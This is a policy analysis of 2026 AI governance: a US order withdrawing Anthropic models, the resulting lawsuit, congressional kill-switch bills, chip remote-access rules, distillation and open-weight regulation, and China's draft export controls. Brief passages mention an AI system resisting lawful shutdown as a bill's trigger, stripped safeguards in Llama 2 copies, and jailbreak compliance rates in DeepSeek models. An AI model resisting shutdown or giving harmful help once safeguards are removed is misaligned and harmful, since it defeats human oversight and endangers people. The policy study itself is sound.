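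The government's theory could work against it. If every answer releases the model's technology, Anthropic had already released it to a huge number of people before the letter arrived, and the exception looks stronger. If answers don't release the technology, the exception probably fails, but Anthropic doesn't need it because there was no export. A court might still take a middle position, for instance that a paid service under terms of use releases technology to each customer without disseminating it to the public. This argument doesn't help Anthropic with Mythos 5, which it never offered to the public.

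Other laws fit no better. Commerce could have added a category for model weights to its control list, but in May 2025 it announced the repeal of the rule that would have done so, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a law on national emergencies. But the act forbids controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a chatbot's answers.

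Rozenshtein called the order's legal authority plausible three days after it was issued, before its text was public. The Harvard Law Review, which had the text, considers the order's legal basis novel and uncertain. The Review's view seems better founded because it takes account of section 744.22, which Rozenshtein had not seen cited.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The first legal challenge came from Legion LegalTech, a start-up that makes AI tools for lawyers and had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., on 23 June and asked the court to restore its access while the case continued. According to TechSpot, the company said each day without the model was eroding its ability to survive.

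Legion argues in its complaint that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) names the 2018 Act and IEEPA among the laws in question. Legion also raises IEEPA's ban on controlling informational materials, which would matter mainly if the government relied on IEEPA instead of the law Lutnick cited.

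Rasser considers Legion's argument from the major questions doctrine its most consequential. Under that doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court had used it in February 2026 to strike down the administration's emergency tariffs. If judges applied the doctrine to AI, the government would need a statute that plainly let it withdraw models, and arguments about the word "release" would matter much less.

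Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (2026) describes Legion as a Canadian company, while TechSpot places it in San Jose. The difference affects what kind of injury it suffered. A Canadian company would have lost access even if Anthropic had done only what the letter required, whereas an American one lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell its customers apart. The government could therefore argue that an American plaintiff's complaint was with Anthropic.

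No ruling in the case had been publicly reported by early December 2026. Legion no longer needed emergency relief once Fable returned on 1 July, and the government could ask the court to dismiss the rest of the case as moot. Legion could respond that Commerce might send another letter at any time. Unless a judge accepts that argument, the main legal question about the June order may go unanswered until the government issues another order.

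### The bills that would replace such letters

Two bills introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July would give the government an explicit power to stop a model. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917).

| | Letter of 12 June | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
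| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who orders | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Trigger | A national security concern that the letter did not detail | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened |
| Chance to respond first | No formal process | Notice and time to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close | None required |
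| Time limit | None reported | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | None |
| Appeal | None set out | Hearing within the department, then a federal court | Petition within 48 hours, then a federal appeals court |
| Publication | Never officially published | Final orders, with redactions | Report to Congress |
| Maximum civil penalty for defiance | Not stated | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

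The FRONTIER Act would cover anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, by the deaths or damage a single incident could cause. The kinds of incident that count include a model giving help with a cyber weapon when that help is not otherwise publicly available. The June dispute would have mattered a great deal under that definition, since Anthropic's whole defence was that other models could give the same help.

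Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination before issuing a final one. The provisional order would have to describe the danger, the restrictions, the conditions for ending them and anything the developer could do to remove the risk. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would need a written finding with its factual basis.

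Anthropic would have learned much more under this procedure but might not have got its models back sooner. If Lutnick had served a provisional order on 12 June, it could have lasted until 27 July, almost four weeks longer than the real controls. Courts could generally not have reviewed it until he issued a final order, so Legion could not have won a quick injunction. The bill would also let the Secretary restrict use by "categories of persons", so an order limited to foreigners would still be possible, and a developer that couldn't identify them would have the same problem.

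The bill would make section 8 the federal government's only way to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to prevent improvised orders, but a future secretary might send another export letter and say it concerned military intelligence. The sponsors could close this gap by naming export controls in the clause.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require some AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a system, cut off particular users and shut the system down. The requirement would apply to companies that offer others a system developed with more than $100 million of computing, at US cloud prices, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The government could order them to use these abilities after a "covered incident", such as a system resisting a lawful shutdown, or its unintended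 behaviour killing ten people or causing $100 million in losses.

This bill would not have allowed the June order, because a weakness found by researchers is not an incident. The bill also excludes anything that happens during red-teaming or other structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to the breach at Hugging Face, which began during OpenAI's own test of an unreleased model. The event that drew attention to the bill might therefore have fallen outside it. Since the bill would not be the exclusive route, Commerce could keep sending export letters.

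Rasser wants an option between doing nothing and switching a model off. He proposes an independent agency that could check a specific claim of danger within 72 hours, issue a temporary order if necessary, and publish a written decision within 30 days. A narrow jailbreak might require a repair and closer monitoring, while a serious one could mean limiting access to vetted users. Capacity would be a difficulty, because he would build the agency around CAISI, which has roughly 30 staff.

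Neither bill has become law. As of 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In late November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors are rewriting a different part of it. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new safety transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on frontier developers. States could keep stricter laws under the revision Trahan summarized on 19 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but the new text has not appeared.

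Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Lieu will join the House leadership in January. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain, since Trump could veto whatever Congress passes. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

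## When do regulators act on app stores, search engines and cloud providers instead of developers?

The Commerce Department could stop Fable 5 with one letter because Anthropic was an American company and complied the same evening. Many developers are harder to reach. The maker of an app that undresses people in photographs may be an anonymous person with a shell company abroad. US inspectors cannot reach a Chinese laboratory that trains models on rented American chips in Indonesia.

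In cases like these, regulators often act on a company that the developer depends on, an approach called intermediary enforcement. That company is usually an app store, search engine, cloud provider or payment provider between the developer and its users, but it can also be a supplier of the developer's computing power. Regulators have gone to app stores and search engines about cheap consumer apps, and to chip sellers and data centres about laboratories that build advanced models.

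### Kraakman's four conditions

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman gave the standard account of this approach in *Gatekeepers* (1986), an article on when the law should hold one party responsible for failing to stop another's wrongdoing. A gatekeeper is someone whose cooperation the wrongdoer needs and who can refuse it, such as an accountant who won't sign false accounts. Kraakman thought this kind of liability was likely to work under four conditions:

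1. The penalties that a state can realistically impose don't deter the wrongdoers.
2. Gatekeepers don't have enough reason of their own to stop them.
3. Gatekeepers can and will stop the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoers look for another route.
4. The law can get gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Undressing apps easily meet the first condition, because fines for small companies are low and the owners are hard to find. It is less clear whether they meet the second. App stores earn a commission on sales, but Apple and Google also have reputations to protect, and their rules already ban such apps.

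Gatekeepers are practical targets for regulators because there are so few of them. If 100 developers each list an undressing app in both of the big stores, a regulator can talk to two companies instead of looking for 100 developers.

### The European Commission's questions to Apple, Google and Meta

On 2 December 2026, the day the EU's ban on intimate-image tools took effect, the Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. The ban is part of the AI Act, but the requests rely on the DSA's existing duties on systemic risk.

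The European Commission said that app stores are often the main way people get these apps, and that people also find them through search engines. It asked the companies whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, what they were doing to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps, and how they were dealing with related risks.

Kommersant's *Apple и Google обязали представить отчеты о борьбе с дипфейк-порно в ЕС* (2026), citing the news agency AFP, reports that the EU's requests for Apple and Google to report on how they fight deepfake porn are not a finding that either company broke the law, though such requests can lead to investigations and fines. Apple's turnover is more than $400 billion a year, so the DSA's maximum fine of 6% of turnover would exceed $24 billion. Even a small chance of such a fine could influence Apple more than a guaranteed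 fine would influence a small undressing app.

The Commission would find it hard to justify a fine just because one bad app got through. The DSA's risk duties concern how a service deals with a problem overall, and the Act forbids governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything on their services. A store that removed an app within hours of a complaint and then searched for similar ones would have a good defence.

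The new ban helps app stores by making apps built to digitally undress people without their consent plainly illegal throughout the EU, but general image editors are harder to judge. A store's reviewers examine the app on a phone, while the model that makes the pictures usually runs on the developer's servers. An app could therefore pass review as a tool for trying on clothes and later start producing nude images without changing anything the reviewers had seen.

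### The American lawsuit and the letters to payment companies

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, directly sued the companies and people behind 16 undressing websites, which he said had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. In June 2025 his office reported that ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California, and that one operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000.

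That is a good result for one city's lawyers, but it took about ten months, and an operator who closes a site can open another under a new name.

In August 2025 the attorneys general of 47 states and territories wrote to payment companies, asking them to stop serving sellers of deepfake intimate images and of the tools that make them. They also asked search engines to make this material harder to find. Payment companies are useful gatekeepers because most operators want to be paid, although some could switch to cryptocurrency or rely on advertising.

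The letters were only requests, but the Commission can fine a company that answers its questions with false or incomplete information. Britain's Online Safety Act goes further, letting Ofcom ask a court to order payment and advertising companies to stop dealing with a service that breaks the Act.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Laboratories need thousands of advanced chips to build advanced models, but they don't need an app store. Since October 2022, the United States has increasingly restricted sales of these chips to Chinese companies, and many of those companies have responded by renting the chips instead.

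National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that a US rule of October 2023 barred companies from sending advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly cover renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. According to a JPMorgan report cited in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to addresses in Singapore rose from 8% to 22% in the years after the controls began, though a billing address doesn't prove where chips end up or who uses them.

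The US response, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre abroad to have a licence if they know the centre will supply a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau decides each application individually.

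The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second times the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, close to the 750 that Reuters reported.

Even the largest group of chips a company can rent without a licence would be slow for training a frontier model. Assuming they ran at 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would need a little over a year to do 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, and more than ten years to do 10^26. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the licensing threshold notably low and says the Biden administration's abandoned AI Diffusion Rule allowed exports of more than twice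 as much without a licence.

The data centre in this table is invented. It is in Finland and has American chips.

| What the data centre does | Licence needed? |
| --- | --- |
| Rents 500 H100s to a laboratory in Beijing | No, this is about 7.9 million TPP |
| Rents 400 H100s to the laboratory at each of two linked sites | Yes, because linked sites count together |
| Rents 2,000 H100s to the laboratory's subsidiary in Singapore | Yes, because the ultimate parent is in China |
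| Rents 2,000 H100s to a French start-up that trains a model for the laboratory | Yes, if the supplier has reason to know |
| Rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese online shop, only to recommend products | No, if the supplier reports it to the Bureau |

WilmerHale notes that the exception for recommendations excludes any system designed or used to generate new content, so the online shop would lose it if the same system also wrote product descriptions. To rely on the exception safely, the data centre would have to know what its customer's software does.

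The rule can also apply to chips delivered years ago. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a centre abroad starts supplying restricted computing after the original sale, its owner or operator must get authorisation. Centres that were doing so before publication need a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to continue.

Chip suppliers can't avoid the duty by not asking questions. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the Bureau presumes that a supplier knew about the forbidden use if the data centre can't or won't give enough information about its customers. A data centre that promised its customers secrecy might therefore struggle to buy chips.

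Anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, whatever the chips are for, unless the recipient has US headquarters or a US parent company and the supplier files monthly reports. The Bureau also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exports of model weights.

### Whether the Bureau had the power to do this

The chip rule reopens a question from the Fable dispute, because the Bureau had previously advised that cloud computing was a service and that the export regulations did not cover it. According to WilmerHale, the Bureau had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers.

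The House passed that bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the bill would let the government control remote use only if it found that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee and has not become law.

The Bureau's best argument is probably that it regulates chips, not the service of renting them out. This works well for new shipments, since chip exporters have always had to consider what the buyer will do with the chips. The argument is weaker for a Finnish data centre that bought its chips in 2024 and accepts a Chinese customer in 2027, because the Bureau treats the new use as a transfer within Finland even though the chips don't move. A court might accept the part of the rule on shipments and reject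 the part on chips already installed.

The government may also have been divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement between agencies.

The Bureau also claims that its 2023 rule already covered some rentals, such as those where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It wants companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the Bureau's claims about past arrangements "contestable". An operator that relied on the earlier advice could reasonably feel misled, and by reporting itself it gives up the chance to argue that it did nothing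 wrong.

Congress may soon pass other chip bills instead. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act to the annual defence bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three, said every chip leaving the country should carry a tag showing where it goes. A tag could reveal that a chip had been smuggled into China, but not that a Chinese company was renting one in Malaysia. The Remote Access Security Act is not among the three, and it will lapse in January unless the Senate acts.

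### Should cloud providers identify their customers?

The November rule applies to data centres outside the United States, so it does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. Proposals to address that gap mostly involve asking cloud providers to identify their customers.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. A bill introduced in June 2026 by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, asks for much less. The Cloud Security Act would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to Commerce, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), by the news agency IANS. The bill could help providers that already suspect misuse, but it would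 not give reluctant providers a reason to look for it.

Checking a customer's name and passport would do little to show whether the November rule applies, because the rule depends on who ultimately owns or controls the customer, and sometimes on who the customer's own clients are. A company in Singapore with a Singaporean director might belong to a group in Shenzhen. A cloud provider would need ownership records to find this out, and for the French start-up in the table it would also need to ask whose model the start-up was training.

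ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia told buyers it would not sell to anyone who rents more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. This limit is much looser than the government's. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,000 of them to Chinese companies and stay within Nvidia's limit, although that is more than five times the government's licensing threshold.

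### Developers as gatekeepers against distillation

OpenAI and Anthropic also control access to their models' answers, which rival laboratories want for distillation. Neither company offers its models in China, so a Chinese laboratory usually has to get the answers through someone else's account.

Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It described proxy services that resell access through large networks of accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

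Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, which an office worker who relied on Claude might reach in a month or two. A limit on each account would therefore catch very little. The developer has to look for signs that accounts are linked, such as shared payment details or nearly identical requests arriving at the same time.

By September, Anthropic was reporting nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times. Anthropic blamed Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. Anthropic's two totals cover different sets of companies, so comparing them is a poor way to judge how fast distillation is growing. Both also come from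 Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't check.

Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model. It told China's *National Business Daily* in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. This doesn't fully answer the accusation, since a model with a new architecture can still learn from Claude's answers. But Anthropic's count doesn't show how much K3 gained from them. Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions for its later report.

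Unlike app stores, developers have a strong reason of their own to stop distillation, because it helps their competitors. Their efforts seem to be having some effect. People familiar with the companies told Reuters that stronger safeguards had partly caused the delay to Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and had also slowed Moonshot. One of them said Moonshot had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. Google and Meta did not immediately comment. If Moonshot did switch, Kraakman's third condition isn't met, because the wrongdoer has found other models to distill from.

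### Burdens, workarounds and mistakes

The app-store approach puts most of the work on a few very rich companies that already review every app, while the chip rule spreads it much more widely. A Norwegian data centre with no Chinese customers still has to collect enough ownership records to prove to its suppliers that it has none. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the same warning to those who finance data centres. A large American cloud company can afford a department for this, while a small regional operator might turn away customers with complicated ownership.

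An app store is much easier to get around. Someone who can't find an undressing app there can use a website, which takes a few minutes and no technical skill. If Google Search removes the site from its results, a friend can still send the address. These measures probably work best on people who are only curious, including many teenagers, and worst on people determined to humiliate a particular person.

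A laboratory can't replace thousands of chips that quickly. The Business Times reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major models but expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing, and that capacity in China could not make up the difference. The company has looked for computing in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chip makers about using their processors. The Information reported that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

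The rule applies worldwide, so Moonshot would still be covered if it moved to Europe. It could rent a few hundred H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without any of them passing the threshold. That would be enough for many small experiments, but joining the sites to train one large model would probably make them "linked" and require a licence. These accounts of Moonshot's plans come from unnamed people and date from only weeks after the rule began, so the real delay could be shorter.

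Mistakes also do more harm in the chip market. If Apple wrongly removes a swimwear company's fitting app, the developer loses its main route to customers, but it can complain and perhaps return within days. If a chip supplier wrongly decides that a data centre serves a Chinese company, the centre may wait months for hardware it has already built a hall to hold. Companies may also go further than the law requires. The *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, although the rule only requires a licence for sales to those countries. A Malaysian hospital or university that wanted the servers would lose out even if nobody suspected it of wrongdoing.

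Blocking distillation can hurt many honest users even when the detector is accurate. Suppose a developer has 40 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches all of those but wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000. The developer would ban about 40,000 honest users, so more than 60% of its bans would be mistakes. Some of those users might be researchers or software companies that send many similar requests to test the model. The developer could ask flagged users for proof of identity before banning them, which would spare most honest users but give resellers more time to collect answers.

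## What can be regulated once a model's weights are public?

OpenAI and Anthropic can ban an account they suspect of distillation because every request passes through their servers. The developer of an open-weight model can't ban users, monitor them or patch the model once people run their own copies. Governments can still regulate the developer before release, the companies that host or use copies, and any app the developer runs itself.

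On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, published the weights of R1, a reasoning model nearly as good as the best American ones at the time. The MIT licence on the weights lets anyone use, alter and sell copies. DeepSeek also offered R1 free through its own app and website, which sent users' conversations to servers in China. Within weeks, regulators and governments in several countries had acted against the app, but the weights stayed online.

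### Why tests of the original don't carry over

A developer tests one version of a model before publishing it. Toh and Jain call this version A and its descendants A1 to An. People make the descendants by fine-tuning A, stripping its safeguards, compressing it to run on cheaper hardware, merging it with other models or connecting it to tools so it can act as an agent. A good test result for A is weak evidence about any of its descendants, and nobody has to test them before use.

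Some people remove safeguards on purpose. *How to Regulate Unsecured "Open-Source" AI* (Harris, 2023) describes a Berkeley student who took 15 minutes to install "Llama 2 Uncensored", a copy of Meta's model without its safety features, on a laptop. The model gave compelling, if not fully coherent, answers about building a bomb. Others weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else, and standard tests often did not detect the change. People can also alter a model to fix a fault. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions Chinese censorship had taught the model to avoid.

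A developer can partly solve this problem by testing the most dangerous version an attacker could make. OpenAI did this before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It fine-tuned the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version fell short of OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability. This kind of test is much more informative than checking whether the original model refuses harmful requests. But OpenAI could use only the methods and tools of 2025, and the weights will still be available to people who have better methods and tools.

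### What the measures against DeepSeek reached

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 what personal data it collected and where it stored that data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante rejected this answer and on 30 January ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before.

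South Korea's privacy regulator got more cooperation. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there on 15 February 2025, although people who already had the app could keep using it and the website still worked. In April the regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent. The data included their prompts, which went to a company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The regulator told DeepSeek to delete those prompts, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

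In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The Act required the companies to review her report but not to agree with it. Many governments, including those of Taiwan, Australia, Texas and New York, also barred their staff from using DeepSeek on official devices or systems.

| Measure | What it reached | What it left alone |
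| --- | --- | --- |
| Italian order, January 2025 | DeepSeek's own service for people in Italy | Copies of R1 on anybody else's servers |
| South Korean suspension, February to April 2025 | New installations of the app | Existing users, the website and the weights |
| Berlin's report to the app stores, June 2025 | The app's listing, if the stores agreed | The website and the weights |
| Bans on official devices | Public employees at work | Everyone else |

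A company in Milan could have downloaded R1 the day after the Garante's order and run it on its own computers. That would not have defeated the order's purpose, because the Garante was worried that DeepSeek took Italians' data and would not explain what it did with them, and the Milan copy would not send DeepSeek any data. The Milan company would have to answer to the Garante for its own users' data. Microsoft had also been offering R1 from its own cloud since 29 January, and customers who used it there dealt with Microsoft, not DeepSeek.

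The Czech cybersecurity agency's July 2025 warning covered DeepSeek's apps, website and API, but explicitly excluded open models that an organisation runs locally with no contact with DeepSeek's servers.

Measures like these would do little about a danger in the model itself. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined three DeepSeek models in September 2025 and reported that the most secure complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, against 8% for the American models it used for comparison. DeepSeek could train its next model to resist the jailbreak but could not correct the copies people already had. However, CAISI could test the models without DeepSeek's permission, whereas it needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

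Laws on how a model is used still work when the user is a company. An EU employer who screens job applicants with R1 has the same duties as one who uses ChatGPT, and a business that builds an undressing app on an open image model breaks the EU's new ban like any other provider. Regulators have far fewer ways to act when a private person runs the model at home. Criminal law may cover what that person does with the output, but the police would first have to learn about it.

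### The EU's relief for open-source models

The EU AI Act excuses open-source developers from some of its duties. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to do four things:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give information to businesses that build on the model;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to supply the documentation or the information for businesses, but it still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative there.

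To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research use or sets conditions based on the number of users. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so they probably do not qualify, even though almost anyone can download the weights. A developer that charges for the model itself does not qualify either.

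None of this relief applies to systemic-risk models. The Act presumes systemic risk at 10^25 training operations. Outside estimates put R1's base model at roughly 3 × 10^24, so DeepSeek could claim the relief for R1 unless the Commission designated it a systemic-risk model. The largest Chinese models have since reached about 2 × 10^25, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI cited in the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026). Their developers would owe the full set of duties in the EU, including testing for systemic risks and reporting serious incidents, whatever licence they chose.

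Some of those duties have little effect once the weights are public. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice recognises how hard it is to monitor misuse of an open-weight model, and encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to businesses that build on the model. The Code's commitment to protect a model from theft ends when the developer publishes the weights. The Code also exempts any model less capable than one people can already download, so one strong open release can relax the security commitments for weaker closed models.

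The Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, the provider could remove the file from its own page and ask hosting sites to do the same, but it could not retrieve copies already downloaded. The Commission therefore has most of its influence before release, and afterwards over the developer's next model.

People who modify an open model rarely take on its developer's duties. The guidelines treat them as providers only if the modification used more than about a third of the computing that trained the original, which is about 6.7 × 10^24 operations for a model trained with 2 × 10^25. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less, as the $200 attack on Llama 2-Chat showed. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, $200 buys 100 hours, or about 1.4 × 10^20 operations at 40% of the chip's top speed. The 6.7 × 10^24 threshold is nearly 50,000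 times higher.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed, in Announcement 48, adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The proposal would ban exports of six AI technologies and require licences for 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The bans would cover AI that writes and disguises malicious code capable of attacking critical systems, and models trained on what Chinese law classes as "core data".

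Ordinary open models are more likely to need a licence. The draft would require one to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model meets any of three tests:

1. The developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. It ranks in the global top ten on a public evaluation.

ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations by 20 October, but four had passed 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The size test captures Chinese models better than the operations test because Chinese developers are short of chips and often build models that use only a small part of their weights for each task. Training such a model takes fewer operations than its size suggests. One of the Qwen models, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B,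 has 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters, about 4%, active at a time, going by the usual naming convention. A developer could avoid the size test by stopping just short of 2 trillion parameters, though the draft's other tests might still apply.

The top-ten test could cover almost any model that is popular or good at one task. It counts performance, safety, training efficiency and worldwide use, and the draft doesn't name a body to do the ranking. A fairly weak model with many users abroad might need a licence. A model of any size might also need one if its developer trained it on "important data", a category below core data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe an exclusion that applies if such data make up no more than 0.1% of the training material and the developer meets several other conditions.

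### What China would treat as an export

The Commerce Ministry answered this question on the day it published the draft, and IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces its answers. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. This table uses a hypothetical 3-trillion-parameter model that belongs to a Chinese developer.

| What the developer does | Under the draft |
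| --- | --- |
| Lets foreign customers use the model through an API, app or website | Not an export |
| Puts a lightweight version on customers' own devices | Not an export, but "lightweight" has no detailed definition |
| Installs the model in its own cloud abroad | An export, with an automatic licence available |
| Gives the weights to a foreign bank to run on the bank's servers | An export that needs an ordinary licence |
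| Publishes the weights for everyone | An export, with an automatic licence available |

In the ministry's view, a foreign customer who types a question into a Chinese model receives no Chinese technology. Its position on APIs is the opposite of the one Anthropic attributed to the US Commerce Department in June, when Anthropic read the order as covering any foreigner's use of Fable 5.

The draft would also regulate giving the weights to one bank more strictly than publishing them. This makes more sense as industrial policy than as a rule meant only to keep capable models away from dangerous people, since the bank is far less likely to misuse the weights than some of the people who would download them. ChinaTalk argues that publishing weights has won Chinese companies trust and users around the world, at some cost in revenue, and the ministry said it wanted to support open-source development.

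### Whether open release is caught

The draft does not cover technology that is already public, so people abroad can keep using and copying Kimi K3. It would cover a new release of a model that meets one of the tests, but the ministry says automatic licences would let such exports go ahead more or less upon filing. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes these licences as available only for restricted technologies, not banned ones, so a developer that had trained a model on core data could not count on one.

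The registration requirement took effect on 16 October, before the catalogue was final. Companies must register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, including exports they had begun but not finished by that date. The requirement covers selling a technology abroad, licensing it to foreigners and passing control of it to a foreign owner, and the ministry can add other cases. ChinaTalk links the change-of-control rule to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it. Chinese authorities forced the companies to reverse the deal.

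Publishing weights isn't on that list by name, but the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may mean open releases. Early practice also suggests that open releases are covered. On 22 October a social media account of China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. ChinaTalk had found no DeepSeek model above 2 trillion parameters, so the company presumably registered because of the top-ten test, another entry in the draft, or caution.

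The comment period closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue had been publicly reported by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal. Until the ministries finish, companies must keep registering under rules whose scope Akin calls unsettled.

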